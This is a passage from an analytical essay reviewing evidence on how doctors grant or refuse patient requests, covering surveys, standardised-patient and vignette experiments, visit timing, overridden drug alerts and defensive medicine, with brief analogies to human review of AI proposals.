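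The researchers concluded that doctors seem to give in to inappropriate requests because they fear damaging the relationship or losing time. They inferred this from the problems doctors reported, not from doctors' explanations of why they had complied. Doctors may also have complied because they thought the request was wasteful but harmless, because they weren't sure enough to refuse, or because they feared a lawsuit, a motive that surveys of defensive practice cover directly.

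### Whether knowledge supports refusal

Three things independently predicted whether a doctor refused a request. The odds of refusal were 4.4 times as high when the doctor thought the request inappropriate, and 3.0 times as high when the doctor thought the patient's information inaccurate. Medical specialists' odds of refusing were 2.8 times those of primary care doctors and twice those of surgeons.

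Medical specialists refused 28% of the time, about twice as often as primary care doctors (14%) and surgeons (13%). Specialists' greater knowledge of their own field doesn't by itself explain the difference, since surgeons are specialists too. Better detection of bad requests doesn't explain it either, because the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how each doctor had judged the request and the information. Perhaps medical specialists were more confident in the same judgment, or had less to lose from annoying a patient whom another doctor would continue to look after.

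The two judgments are also opinions, and the researchers had no independent evidence on whether they were right. These data can't distinguish a doctor who confidently misjudges a good request from one who correctly rejects a bad one. The refusal could also have influenced the judgment, since a doctor who has refused someone has a reason to remember the request as unreasonable.

It seems a doctor can hardly refuse a request on medical grounds without some view that it is wrong. But holding that view is clearly not enough to make doctors refuse, since most who held it still granted at least part of the request.

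### Doctors who sign and doctors who decline

Carlsen and Nyborg quote 28 Norwegian doctors who discussed sick leave in five focus groups in 2007. One said that for many conditions patients in effect grant themselves leave, and "we just sign". Others in the group agreed.

In Carlsen and Nyborg's model, doctors grant such approvals because no doctor can verify the symptoms. The interviews only partly fit this explanation. The doctors said that short absences, of up to two or three weeks, mostly involved common ailments with easily observed symptoms, and that they signed these without question. They took more trouble over long absences, where the symptoms were often vague. So they signed most quickly when they could have checked a claim but saw little reason to. This is closer to Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a reviewer stops checking because most proposals are good.

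With long absences, the doctors tried to negotiate a gradual return to work but usually gave in. One said that a flat refusal leaves the situation deadlocked. Several had learned to distrust their own suspicions. One doctor had been short with a patient suspected of shirking, then found out that the patient had a torn meniscus. Another had doubted a patient with back pain who went on to have two operations. Doctors hear about mistakes like these because the patient comes back with a diagnosis, whereas a healthy person who gets an unjustified certificate has no reason to come back and say so.

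We can't tell from these groups how common refusal is. The doctors already knew each other from monthly meetings, and Carlsen and Nyborg report only views that nobody in the groups openly opposed. They also cite a Swedish survey in which 9% of physicians refused a patient's request for sick leave at least once a week, 76% did so at least once a year, and 15% never did.

Chinese doctors gave a rather different account. For *Primary care physician responses to requests by older adults for unnecessary drugs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 doctors from 15 community health centers in two provinces. All of them said they usually declined such requests, but all had granted one at some point.

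Doctors said they most often talked patients out of the request. They described bad reactions that other patients had suffered, or called the patient's son or daughter for help. A few admitted exaggerating. One told an old man with a sore throat that an intravenous drip would age his blood vessels, and he dropped the request. Other doctors sent patients to a hospital or a drugstore, or claimed that the drug was out of stock. Patients turned away in these ways may still get the drug elsewhere.

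Rules made it easier for doctors to refuse. Doctors told patients that the pharmacist would not dispense antibiotics without a blood test, or that the clinic would fine the doctor. Many patients then withdrew the request because they didn't want to get their doctor into trouble, even if they still saw nothing wrong with the drug. The doctor could refuse without seeming to judge the patient, and a second gatekeeper backed the refusal. The Norwegian doctors had no such rule to cite when a patient reported pain.

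Most of the Chinese doctors who gave in said their main concern was their relationship with the patient. One explained that if she annoyed a patient, the patient might choose another doctor to manage a chronic disease, and she would then be unable to complete her assigned work. Others mentioned the time needed to persuade someone, or complaints to administrators. One patient cried and threw things until the doctor compromised. The doctors did limit how much harm they would approve, usually refusing antibiotics and opioids but allowing vitamins and other drugs they considered harmless.

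Xu and colleagues did not count how often any of this happened. The interviewers were general practitioners who knew the participants through the messaging app WeChat, and "I usually decline" is the respectable answer to give a colleague. The Norwegian doctors had less reason to be embarrassed, since they could regard trusting patients as a virtue.

### Patients who bring chatbot answers

In the 2003 survey, 85% of doctors had met a patient with information from the internet, but most said that fewer than a fifth of their patients had ever brought any. Patients now seem to do this much more often. In Wolters Kluwer's *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors*, 60% of US doctors and nurses say patients frequently or very frequently arrive having done research with generative AI. The polling firm Ipsos questioned 355 clinicians and 254 patients for this survey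 in March 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*.

Most clinicians say they engage with the information patients bring. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 56% said they review it and explain how it compares with the evidence they use, and 31% said they bring it into the discussion. Another 10% listen without reviewing it in detail, and 3% try to change the subject. Patients recalled less engagement, with about 39% saying the clinician either didn't fully engage or didn't discuss the information further.

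A smaller survey by Fudan University and partners asked 75 doctors, nearly all at community health centers, what they do when a chatbot's advice conflicts with their own judgment. Shanghai Observer reported the results in *信医生，还是信AI?* (2026) ("Trust the doctor, or trust AI?"). About 48% discuss the advice further with the patient, and 20% explain the difference in detail. Only two doctors reject the AI's advice outright. Their most common worry, shared by 81%, was that the advice is not tailored to the individual patient. Advice that is correct in general can still be wrong for someone who takes another drug or has a second disease, and such advice is harder to dismiss than an obvious mistake.

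None of these answers shows what the doctor finally approved. A doctor can review a chatbot's advice, explain why it is wrong and still write the prescription. The 2003 researchers asked whether the doctor had done what the patient wanted and whether the request was appropriate. The 2026 surveys have no equivalent pair of questions, so we can't say whether doctors give in more or less often than they did then.

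Psychiatrists in *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a Korean study, describe patients who ask for medication because a chatbot recommended it, or who check the psychiatrist's advice against the chatbot's. Agreement between the two sometimes strengthened the patient's trust. In Today's Hospitalist's *Physicians say medical misinformation is interfering with patient care*, 43% of US physicians say that misinformation often or very often contributes to unnecessary tests and procedures. A clinician usually has to order these, so the figure suggests that clinicians grant some unsound requests. But it covers all misinformation, not only misinformation from AI, and the physicians may have been describing their colleagues' decisions rather than their own.

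Doctors still complain about time. Almalki and AlMubarak (2026), in *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, surveyed 393 physicians in Saudi Arabia, of whom 262 had seen a patient with AI information in the previous six months. Of those, 79% said such patients take more time and 66% said such patients make decisions harder. The 2003 figure for lost time was 38%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the American doctors rated one visit as better, worse or no different, while the Saudi doctors agreed or disagreed with a general statement that they spend more time. Almalki and AlMubarak also recruited through social media and could not calculate a response rate.

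Zocdoc's *The AI-Informed Patient* reports a survey of 1,000 US healthcare providers, which the polling firm Censuswide conducted for the company in February 2026. Of those surveyed, 63% said AI information adds time to appointments, and 83% said they have had to correct misinformation from it. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, has warned that general practitioners increasingly have to begin consultations by undoing what an AI has told the patient, according to Pulse.

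Doctors' attitudes appear to have changed little since 2003, when 75% thought the growth of online health information was a good thing. Among Zocdoc's providers, 77% feel positive about patients using AI. Doctors are warier when the patient takes over part of their job. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports that nearly half of the physicians in a 2026 American Medical Association survey would never or rarely want patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results without a physician. Hospital doctors in *Barriers and Facilitators to Physician-Patient Communication in Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* similarly distinguished patients who use AI to learn about their condition from those who use it in place of clinical judgment.

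Few patients say their doctor reacted defensively when they brought up information from AI. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 58% of 524 people who had discussed AI information with a doctor described the reaction as collaborative, 6% as dismissive and 3% as defensive or challenged. The 3% is well below the 17% of doctors who felt challenged in 2003, but a doctor can feel challenged without showing it. People who expected a bad reaction may also have avoided the discussion, which would have kept them out of the sample.

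Many patients don't tell their doctor that they have used AI. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey, most of the 519 people who had used AI before a visit answered "no" when asked about telling the doctor. Their most common reasons were fear of a negative reaction and concern about challenging the doctor's authority. An Australian general practitioner interviewed by InSight+ (2026) could remember only one patient who had volunteered it. Doctors therefore probably underestimate how often they encounter AI advice. A chatbot can also tell a patient which symptoms fit a diagnosis, so the chatbot behind a request may also have shaped the description of symptoms that the doctor uses to judge it.

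## Experiments on how a patient's request changes a prescription

Surveys such as the 2003 one of US doctors cannot isolate the effect of a request. Patients who ask for a drug may be sicker or more insistent than patients who don't, and either could explain why they get more prescriptions. The survey also relied on each doctor's opinion of whether the request was appropriate. Experimenters avoid both problems by writing the patient's case themselves, so they know what the patient has, and by choosing at random which doctors hear a request. With enough doctors, the groups should be similar in everything else, so a large gap in prescribing must come from the request.

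A standardised patient is an actor trained to present the same case to many doctors, usually unannounced, so researchers can see what each doctor actually prescribes. A vignette is a written or filmed case, and doctors say how they would treat it. Every doctor sees an identical case, but people don't always do what they say. Kwan, Boone and colleagues (2022), in *Do private providers give patients what they demand*, used both methods at private clinics in Kenya, with the same case of childhood diarrhoea. About 90% of the staff managed the case correctly in the vignette, but only 75% of the actors' visits ended in correct care.

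### Asking for an antidepressant

Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, sent actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 primary care doctors in California and New York State. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors, and they suspected an actor in 13% of visits. Each doctor saw one actor portraying major depression and one portraying adjustment disorder, a depressed or anxious reaction to an event such as illness or divorce. Antidepressants are a standard treatment for major depression, but their value in adjustment disorder is doubtful. The actor asked for a drug by brand name in about a third of visits, asked about antidepressants in general in another third, and made no request in the rest.

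| Actor's request | Antidepressant for major depression | Antidepressant for adjustment disorder | Difference (points) | Acceptable care for major depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 10% | 21 | 56% |
| Brand name | 53% | 55% | −2 | 90% |
| General | 76% | 39% | 37 | 98% |

Both kinds of request raised prescribing for both major depression and adjustment disorder. Compared with no request, a general request made doctors better at distinguishing the two conditions, while a brand-name request made them worse, and they prescribed about equally often for both. If we count the drug as right for major depression and wrong for adjustment disorder, the difference in the table is the discrimination score, and the checkpoint became nominal once the actor named a brand.

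That is a simplification, since a doctor can treat depression well without a drug. The samples are also small, with about 50 visits in each cell, so the true difference after a brand request could plausibly be 20 points higher or lower. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between brand and general requests.

Naming a brand also affected which drug the doctor chose. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, reports that when actors portraying adjustment disorder asked for Paxil and got an antidepressant, it was Paxil two-thirds of the time. No doctor prescribed Paxil for adjustment disorder when the actor made no request.

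Requests improved the initial care of actors portraying major depression. Kravitz and colleagues counted care as minimally acceptable if the doctor prescribed an antidepressant, made a mental health referral or arranged a follow-up within two weeks. Without a request, 44% of these actors got none of the three. Some of the improvement reflects the extra prescribing, since a prescription alone met the standard. But after brand requests, the share who got a referral or early follow-up without a drug also rose, from 25% to 37%. A proposed treatment, even a biased one, can therefore lead a gatekeeper to address a problem they would otherwise have overlooked.

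A later analysis of the same visits, led by Mitchell Feldman, may help explain why the wording mattered. deGier's *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression* reports that doctors asked on average 0.80 more questions about depression after a general request than after none, but only 0.45 more after a brand request. General requests also made doctors more likely to ask about suicide. Feldman suggested that doctors may take a general request as an invitation to talk and a brand request as a consumer's demand. Doctors asked five to seven questions on average, so the few extra ones probably don't explain the whole difference in prescribing. By analogy, a doctor might examine a patient more fully when an AI system suggests considering depression than when it fills in a prescription for a named drug, but the study did not test this.

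Kravitz and colleagues' results don't show that doctors prescribed against their own judgment. The US National Institute of Mental Health reports that doctors also recorded more diagnoses when the actor made a request (88% versus 65% for depression, and 50% versus 18% for adjustment disorder). The request may have persuaded some doctors, since a patient who asks for an antidepressant reveals something about how bad they feel. Others may have recorded a diagnosis to justify a prescription they had already decided to write.

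### Asking for a stronger painkiller

McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of requests for drugs with known drawbacks. They showed filmed vignettes to 192 US primary care doctors, one of a patient with sciatica (nerve pain that runs from the back down the leg) and one of a patient with knee arthritis. Half the doctors saw the sciatica patient ask for oxycodone, a strong opioid, and the other half saw the same patient ask only for help with the pain. In the arthritis film, the specific request was for Celebrex, a brand-name anti-inflammatory.

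Of the doctors who heard the request for oxycodone, 20% said they would prescribe it, compared with 1% of the others. The share who would prescribe any opioid rose much less, from 55% to 66%, and that difference could be due to chance. The request mainly led doctors to choose strong opioids instead of weak ones. Similarly, patients who asked for Celebrex were much less likely to get a nonselective anti-inflammatory such as ibuprofen. Medical News Today notes that patients who get oxycodone for sciatica or Celebrex for arthritis might have more side effects than they would with the alternatives. An auditor who counted only the total number of opioid prescriptions would probably have missed the switch to stronger ones.

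The patient in the film also gave doctors a reason to be suspicious by mentioning having taken a spouse's leftover oxycodone. A companion analysis, *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior* (Fischer, McKinlay and colleagues, 2017), found that 21% of doctors who heard the request listed drug-seeking (trying to get a drug without a medical need) as a possible diagnosis, compared with 3% of the others. The request therefore made doctors more suspicious on average and also more likely to prescribe the drug.

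These may have been different doctors, though. Across the whole sample, 9% of the suspicious doctors and 11% of the rest would have prescribed oxycodone. That comparison could hide an effect of suspicion, because nearly all the suspicious doctors had heard the request, while more than half of the rest had not, and hardly anyone prescribed oxycodone without a request. Among doctors who heard the request, at most 2 of the 20 suspicious ones (10%) would have prescribed oxycodone, compared with at least 17 of the other 76 (22%). The numbers are too small to establish a difference, but some doctors may well have acted on their suspicion. For opioids overall, the suspicious doctors prescribed about as often as the others.

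The doctors' explanations suggest more uncertainty than acquiescence. Of 95 who discussed the request in recorded interviews, 52 brought up drug-seeking. Only two of those decided it was the most likely explanation, and neither prescribed an opioid. The other 50 were unsure or thought the patient was probably genuine, and 37 of them prescribed one. Their most common reason was that the patient seemed truthful. One doctor mentioned the patient's demeanor, his account of his symptoms and his statement that he was a vice president. As in Carlsen and Nyborg's model, the doctors had to judge pain they couldn't observe directly.

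To find out more, some doctors planned to prescribe a few days' supply, examine the patient or order a scan, and see whether the patient cooperated. In the 2003 survey, this would have counted as partial compliance.

### Antibiotics for an earache

To find out whether doctors approve treatments they doubt, researchers need to measure a doctor's belief separately from the decision. Sirota, Round and colleagues (2017) did this with 305 UK family doctors in *Expectations for antibiotics increase their prescribing*. The doctors read about Sarah, a 15-year-old competitive swimmer with an ear infection. In one version her season was over, and in the other she had important competitions coming up and her mother pressed the doctor to do something. UK guidelines recommended withholding antibiotics in such a case unless the infection got worse, according to CIDRAP's *Study finds patient pressure can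 sway antibiotic prescribing*.

The doctors rated their willingness to prescribe from 0 to 10 and estimated the chance that the infection was bacterial, since antibiotics do nothing against a virus. High expectations raised willingness by a little over half a standard deviation. The estimated chance of a bacterial infection averaged about 40% and did not differ significantly between the two versions. The data were about three times as likely if expectations had no effect on this estimate as if they had one, which is moderate evidence of no effect.

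Sirota and colleagues also varied whether doctors estimated the likelihood of a bacterial infection before or after deciding whether to prescribe. The mother's pressure did not raise the estimates in either order. Higher estimates before the decision would have suggested that the pressure made a bacterial infection seem more likely, while higher estimates afterward would have suggested that doctors were justifying a decision they had already made.

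In signal detection terms, the doctors lowered their criterion for prescribing without changing how they read the evidence. Inability can't explain the difference between the two versions, because both groups read the same symptoms and judged them alike. Inattention is also unlikely, since half of the doctors had estimated the chance of a bacterial infection just before deciding. Acquiescence is therefore the most natural explanation. Doctors also admit to acquiescing in practice. Sirota and colleagues cite a survey in which 45% of family doctors said they had prescribed antibiotics for a viral infection knowing they wouldn't work, and 44% said they had prescribed them to get a patient to leave.

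But the upcoming competition also gave Sarah a better reason to want a quick recovery. Suppose treating a bacterial infection brings a benefit of 1.2, and treating a viral one does harm of 1. A doctor should then prescribe only if the chance of a bacterial infection is above 45%, so she should refuse at 40%. If the competition raises the benefit to 1.8, the threshold falls to 36%, and she should prescribe at 40%. A doctor who reasoned this way would be properly deferring to the patient's interests. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping the competition in both versions and varying only the mother's pressure.

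More experienced doctors were more willing to prescribe overall, but the patient's expectations swayed them about as much as they swayed less experienced doctors. Expectations most influenced doctors who thought a bacterial infection unlikely, and had little influence on those who put the chance above about 70%. A second experiment did not confirm that the influence depended on how likely the doctor thought an infection was.

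That experiment asked 131 family doctors for a yes-or-no decision. Sarah was now 18 and came without her mother, and high expectations roughly doubled the odds of a prescription (an odds ratio of 2.31). The doctors' estimates of the chance of a bacterial infection again stayed the same. Later in the questionnaire, they considered David, a 38-year-old financial advisor with a cold. In one version, he asked directly for antibiotics so he could get back to work. Only 12% of doctors prescribed them, and they did so slightly less often when he asked. The odds ratio of 0.75 had a confidence interval from 0.25 to 2.11, so the request could have greatly reduced the odds of a prescription, doubled them or had no effect, although CIDRAP describes the result as a fall.

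Sirota and colleagues suggest that David's symptoms may have been too obviously unsuited to antibiotics, or that a blunt request may have put doctors off. Wang, Cantarelli and colleagues (2022), in *Patient expectations do matter*, found some support for the second idea. They asked 1,436 hospital doctors in Tuscany which of two patients with respiratory symptoms they would be more likely to give antibiotics, and a request lowered a patient's odds of being chosen by about a fifth. This result is hard to weigh. The researchers expected doctors to favor antibiotics for influenza with pneumonia over chronic lung disease, but the diagnosis did not significantly affect the doctors' choices. Doctors comparing two short descriptions may also guess what the researchers are testing and give the respectable answer.

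Doctors may also respond to a request the patient never made. Jon Hallberg, a family doctor in Minnesota, told CIDRAP that patients mostly press him to make them feel better, and that doctors sometimes mistake this for a request for antibiotics.

### Unneeded drugs in Kenya and China

Kwan and colleagues sent actors to 200 private clinics in Kenya in 2019. Each actor played the mother of an 18-month-old who was at home with watery diarrhoea, and asked for either albendazole, a deworming drug, or amoxicillin, an antibiotic. The child needed neither. The clinics gave or prescribed albendazole to 34% of the actors who asked for it, compared with 3% of those who asked for amoxicillin. Asking for amoxicillin made no clear difference: 11% of those who asked for it got it, compared with 8% of the others. Every actor asked for one of the two drugs, so the trial didn't test what the clinics would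 have done for a mother who asked for nothing.

Kwan and colleagues think the staff may have weighed profit and the patient's satisfaction against how harmful each drug seemed. Albendazole has a reputation for being harmless. The Chinese doctors Xu and colleagues interviewed made similar concessions with vitamins.

The clinics refused amoxicillin to 89% of the actors who asked for it, but gave or prescribed some antibiotic to 55% of them. The rate was 56% among actors who had asked for albendazole. Across all visits, the most common antibiotic was metronidazole, which nobody had requested. A doctor can reject a patient's bad proposal and still make an equally bad decision on their own.

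Hospitals in China had a strong financial reason to prescribe, because drug sales brought in more than half of their revenue and doctors' bonuses often depended on the revenue they generated. Currie, Lin and Meng (2012), in *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand*, trained students to visit hospitals and report mild flu-like symptoms that did not call for antibiotics. Five students visited each hospital, one using a basic script and four using variations of it.

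| Student's script | Share prescribed antibiotics |
|---|---|
| Basic script | 63% |
| Small gift, such as a pen | 50% |
| Showed knowledge of antibiotics | 43% |
| Planned to buy any drugs elsewhere | 12% |
| Showed knowledge and planned to buy elsewhere | 8% |

In an earlier pilot study by Currie, Lin and Zhang, the knowledgeable patient said they had learned from the internet that people with a simple cold or flu should not take antibiotics. So patients' own research can make a doctor a better gatekeeper. But we can't tell whether this worked because the patient might notice a bad prescription, which gives the doctor a reason to be careful, or because the patient had made it clear that they didn't want the drug.

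Prescribing fell most when the hospital no longer stood to profit. If doctors had believed these students needed antibiotics, they would have had no reason to stop prescribing them when the students planned to buy them elsewhere, so most of the overuse can't be due to ignorance. The effect of the gift is consistent with this, since a doctor who wants to return a kindness can spare the patient the cost of a useless drug.

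None of the students in the earlier experiment asked for antibiotics. Currie, Lin and Meng (2014), in *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China*, tried to separate the effect of patient demand from that of financial incentives. According to Kwan and colleagues' review, *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, a request raised the antibiotic prescription rate from 55% to 85%, but the rate fell to 14% when patients also said they would buy their medicine from an outside pharmacist. That is close to the 12% in the earlier experiment when the student planned to buy elsewhere. Chinese doctors seem to have granted requests mainly when their hospital profited from them.

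### Long relationships and repeated requests

The actors in these experiments come once, ask once and accept the answer, whereas a real patient may keep arguing until the doctor gives in, or may leave for another doctor. Doctors in the 2003 survey often reported a worse relationship with the patient after refusing, but a doctor seeing a patient for the first time has little relationship to damage. The experiments may therefore understate the pressure on a family doctor who has seen the same patient for ten years.

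A long relationship also gives the doctor information. Fischer and colleagues told doctors that the man or woman in the film was an established patient with a new complaint. Of the 50 doctors who doubted that the patient was seeking drugs or were unsure, 13 mentioned how well they knew the patient. One imagined several years without a suspicious request and reasoned from that. A doctor with a real history might refuse some patients more confidently and trust others more readily, and it isn't clear which would happen more often.

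Kwan and colleagues describe a trial with real patients, in which Lopez and colleagues offered discounts on malaria treatment at 60 health facilities in Bamako, Mali. More patients got the treatment when they could ask for the discount themselves than when doctors controlled the vouchers, and the excess treatment went to milder cases. This supports the actor studies' finding that patient demand can drive overuse, but the trial also covers only one illness and one decision.

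Repetition could matter most for the doctors who planned to prescribe three days of oxycodone and then reassess. Whether that plan protects the patient depends on what the doctor does when the patient comes back for more, and the film ended before then. In Wang and colleagues' study, Italian doctors had about 15% higher odds of choosing antibiotics for a patient if they had supposedly prescribed them to that patient before in similar circumstances. If doctors behave the same way in practice, each approval makes the next one a little more likely.

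## Medical records on time pressure and fear of lawsuits

Electronic health records show what doctors do when they run an hour late, which is harder to arrange in an experiment than scripting what a patient says. But patients aren't assigned at random, so the ones a doctor sees in a rush may differ from the ones she sees when she has time.

### Short visits

*Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing* (Neprash, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2023) examined 8.1 million visits to 8,091 US primary care doctors in 2017. The clinics' software logged when the doctor opened and closed the examination stage, which gave the length of each visit. The researchers looked for three kinds of questionable prescription.

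| Prescription | Visits examined | Share of visits with the prescription | Change per extra minute (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for an upper respiratory infection | 222,667 | 55.7% | −0.11 |
| Opioid together with a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) for pain | 1,571,935 | 3.4% | −0.01 |
| Drug that people aged 65 or older should avoid | 2,756,365 | 1.1% | +0.004 |

Longer visits were associated with slightly fewer inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions. If the association is causal, ten more minutes would cut the rate from 55.7% to 54.6%. Booking longer appointments would have even less effect, because visits scheduled for 30 minutes lasted only 4 minutes longer than visits scheduled for 10. At that rate, a clinic would have to add 20 minutes to about 230 scheduled appointments to prevent one inappropriate prescription.

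Risky prescriptions for older patients were slightly more common in longer visits, though Neprash and colleagues consider the increase too small to matter clinically. They suggest that in a visit about a cold, doctor and patient spend any extra time on the cold, while an older patient with five conditions may spend it on something other than the risky drug. Many of these prescriptions may also have been refills, which take less time than discussing whether to stop the drug. Extra time probably helps a reviewer only if she spends it on the doubtful item.

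The researchers compared each doctor's longer visits with the same doctor's shorter ones, so the results can't be due to some doctors both having shorter visits and prescribing more antibiotics. They also adjusted for the patient's age, insurance, number of diagnoses and chronic conditions. But a visit may be short because the doctor wrote a prescription, which is a quick way to end it. In a longer visit, a doctor may also settle on a different diagnosis that justifies the antibiotic, which takes the visit out of the sample.

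Even a causal effect would not show that more time helps doctors tell which patients need antibiotics. The study counted antibiotics given to patients who shouldn't have had them, but not antibiotics withheld from patients who needed them. Doctors with more time might judge this better, or they might prescribe less to everyone.

### Late in the day

An appointment's time of day is better evidence than its length, because it is set before the doctor decides anything. Jeffrey Linder and colleagues used it in a 2014 study of 21,867 visits by adults with acute respiratory infections. According to HealthDay (2014), about five more patients in every hundred received antibiotics at the end of a clinic session than at the beginning. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians more likely to make mistakes in the afternoon* reports that doctors were 26% more likely to prescribe in the fourth hour than in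 the first. The 26% is probably an increase in the odds, since doctors prescribed antibiotics in 44% of visits overall and five extra patients per hundred would raise the prescribing rate by only about 12%.

Linder attributed the rise to doctors getting worn down. An alternative explanation is that sicker patients come later. Neprash and Barnett (2019), in *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Opioid Prescribing*, did more to rule this out. They examined 678,319 appointments with 5,603 US primary care doctors for patients with a new painful condition and no recorded opioid prescription in the past year. They included only appointments booked more than 48 hours ahead, so that patients in sudden severe pain would not be concentrated in the leftover slots.

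Doctors prescribed opioids in 4.0% of their first three appointments of the day and in 5.3% of the 19th to 21st, an increase of a third. If the rate had stayed at its early level, they would have written 4,459 fewer opioid prescriptions, or about 14% of the total.

Lateness had a similar effect. Opioid prescribing rose from 4.4% when the appointment started less than 10 minutes late to 5.2% when it started an hour or more late. This comparison adjusts for the hour of the day, and it is the more convincing of the two because patients can't know when they book that the doctor will be running late.

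Neprash and Barnett also checked decisions that time pressure should not affect in the same way. Prescriptions for anti-inflammatory drugs stayed at about 14% and referrals to physiotherapy at about 7%, however late the appointment. If the later patients had simply been in more pain, doctors should have given them more of these pain treatments too. New prescriptions for statins and blood pressure drugs didn't rise either.

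That makes it unlikely that differences between patients explain the increase, but it doesn't prove that doctors were rushing. A patient who has waited an hour may be annoyed, and the doctor may prescribe an opioid to make up for the wait. Tiredness doesn't fit perfectly either, because about a third of the day's increase had already happened by the fourth to sixth appointments. The records also don't show how severe the pain was, so nobody can say which of the extra prescriptions were wrong.

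Two other studies found no such pattern. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, a study of Israeli military clinics, found no consistent trend in antibiotic prescribing over the day. Doctors there prescribed antibiotics in fewer than 10% of visits for upper respiratory infections, so refusing may have been routine and taken little effort. *The association between primary care appointment lengths and opioid prescribing* found that patients in Minnesota with acute pain and no previous opioid use were less likely to get an opioid in a 15-minute appointment than in a longer one. But only 1,233 of the 45,471 visits were in 15-minute slots. Staff may have kept those slots for simple problems, and the researchers could match patients only on what the records contained.

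Tired doctors provide some kinds of care less often. Neprash and Barnett cite single-center studies in which flu vaccination fell from 44% to 32% over the day and mammogram orders fell from 64% to 48%. A doctor has to raise these subjects and explain them, whereas prescribing an opioid can end a difficult conversation. Time pressure seems to favor whichever choice takes less effort. At most AI checkpoints that choice is approval, but if reviewers had to write a paragraph to approve and could refuse with one click, they would probably refuse too often.

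### Drug alerts that doctors override

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and unsuitable doses. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Because overriding an alert means refusing a machine's proposal, these records show that doctors often refuse most of what a machine proposes.

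In many of these studies, pharmacists or doctors later reviewed a sample of overrides and judged whether each was appropriate. AHRQ PSNet (2019), a patient-safety site run by the US health research agency, summarizes a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 warnings about drugs risky for patients with weak kidneys. AHRQ PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (2020) describes more than 16,000 drug-interaction warnings in a new ordering system, and *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examines 24,849 such warnings in primary care.

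| Type of alert | Share overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides, as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy, hospital patients | 81% | 96% | 3% |
| Weak kidneys, outpatients | 78% | 29% | 55% |
| Drug interaction, new ordering system | 96% | 45% | 52% |
| Drug interaction, primary care | 60% | 68% | 19% |

Doctors overrode the allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, so the override rate alone would not have shown that nearly all the allergy overrides were reasonable while most of the kidney overrides were not. The allergy overrides were reasonable in many cases because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble.

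The last column is approximate because reviewers judged samples. In the primary care study, the sample covered only the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, but criteria differed between studies, and the share of interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across the studies in Poly and colleagues' review. The share also varied for kidney overrides. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* reports 12%, Becker's Hospital Review reports 2.2% at a large hospital, and one intensive care study found 87.5%.

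Doctors can have a high share of appropriate overrides without reading the alerts. Suppose a system issues 1,000 allergy alerts and doctors override 800, 96% of them appropriately, so that they wrongly dismiss 32. If all 200 alerts they accepted were useful, they heeded 200 of 232 useful alerts and no useless ones, for a discrimination of 0.86. But if only 4% of all alerts were useful and the doctors picked 200 to accept at random, reviewers would still find about 96% of the overrides appropriate, and the discrimination would be zero. To tell these cases apart, reviewers would have to judge the accepted alerts as well.

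An alert can also be useful even when the log records an override. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* notes that a doctor may override an interaction alert and then respond to it by stopping one of the drugs or ordering a heart tracing.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to find out why doctors dismiss so many alerts. They studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who each typically received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats for the same patient within the same year.

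Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that the clinician would accept a given reminder. Each 5-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a further 10% drop. The number of patients or visits per year made no difference. That is weak evidence against time pressure, because a part-time doctor with few patients can be just as rushed on the days she works.

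The researchers had also expected clinicians to respond to an alert less often over time. They tracked six new reminders and found no such decline, although they cite another study in which the response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The results for drug alerts are less certain because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for the rate to fall.

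Repetition may lower acceptance for a good reason. A doctor who checked an interaction in March and decided it was safe for this patient has little to learn from the same alert in June. But she may also dismiss a new alert. In the kidney study, the 40 prescribers who received the most alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among the rest. They may have been tired of the alerts, or have treated more kidney patients and known when the drug was safe. But the prescribers who overrode alerts most often made slightly less appropriate decisions than the others, which counts against the second explanation.

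### What doctors do when patients can't sue

Defensive practice is care chosen to lower the risk of a complaint or lawsuit rather than to help the patient. Many doctors worry about being sued. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of Society of Breast Imaging members in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. But a survey of worry doesn't measure how much care is defensive, and doctors who dislike malpractice law have a reason to exaggerate. Comparing the care of patients who can sue with that of patients who can't gives better evidence.

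The US military's health system provides such a comparison. Active-duty patients treated by military doctors on a base cannot sue for malpractice. Their family members can, even in the same hospital, and everyone can sue if treated at a civilian hospital. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these rules to estimate the effects of the threat of a lawsuit. Their data covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018).

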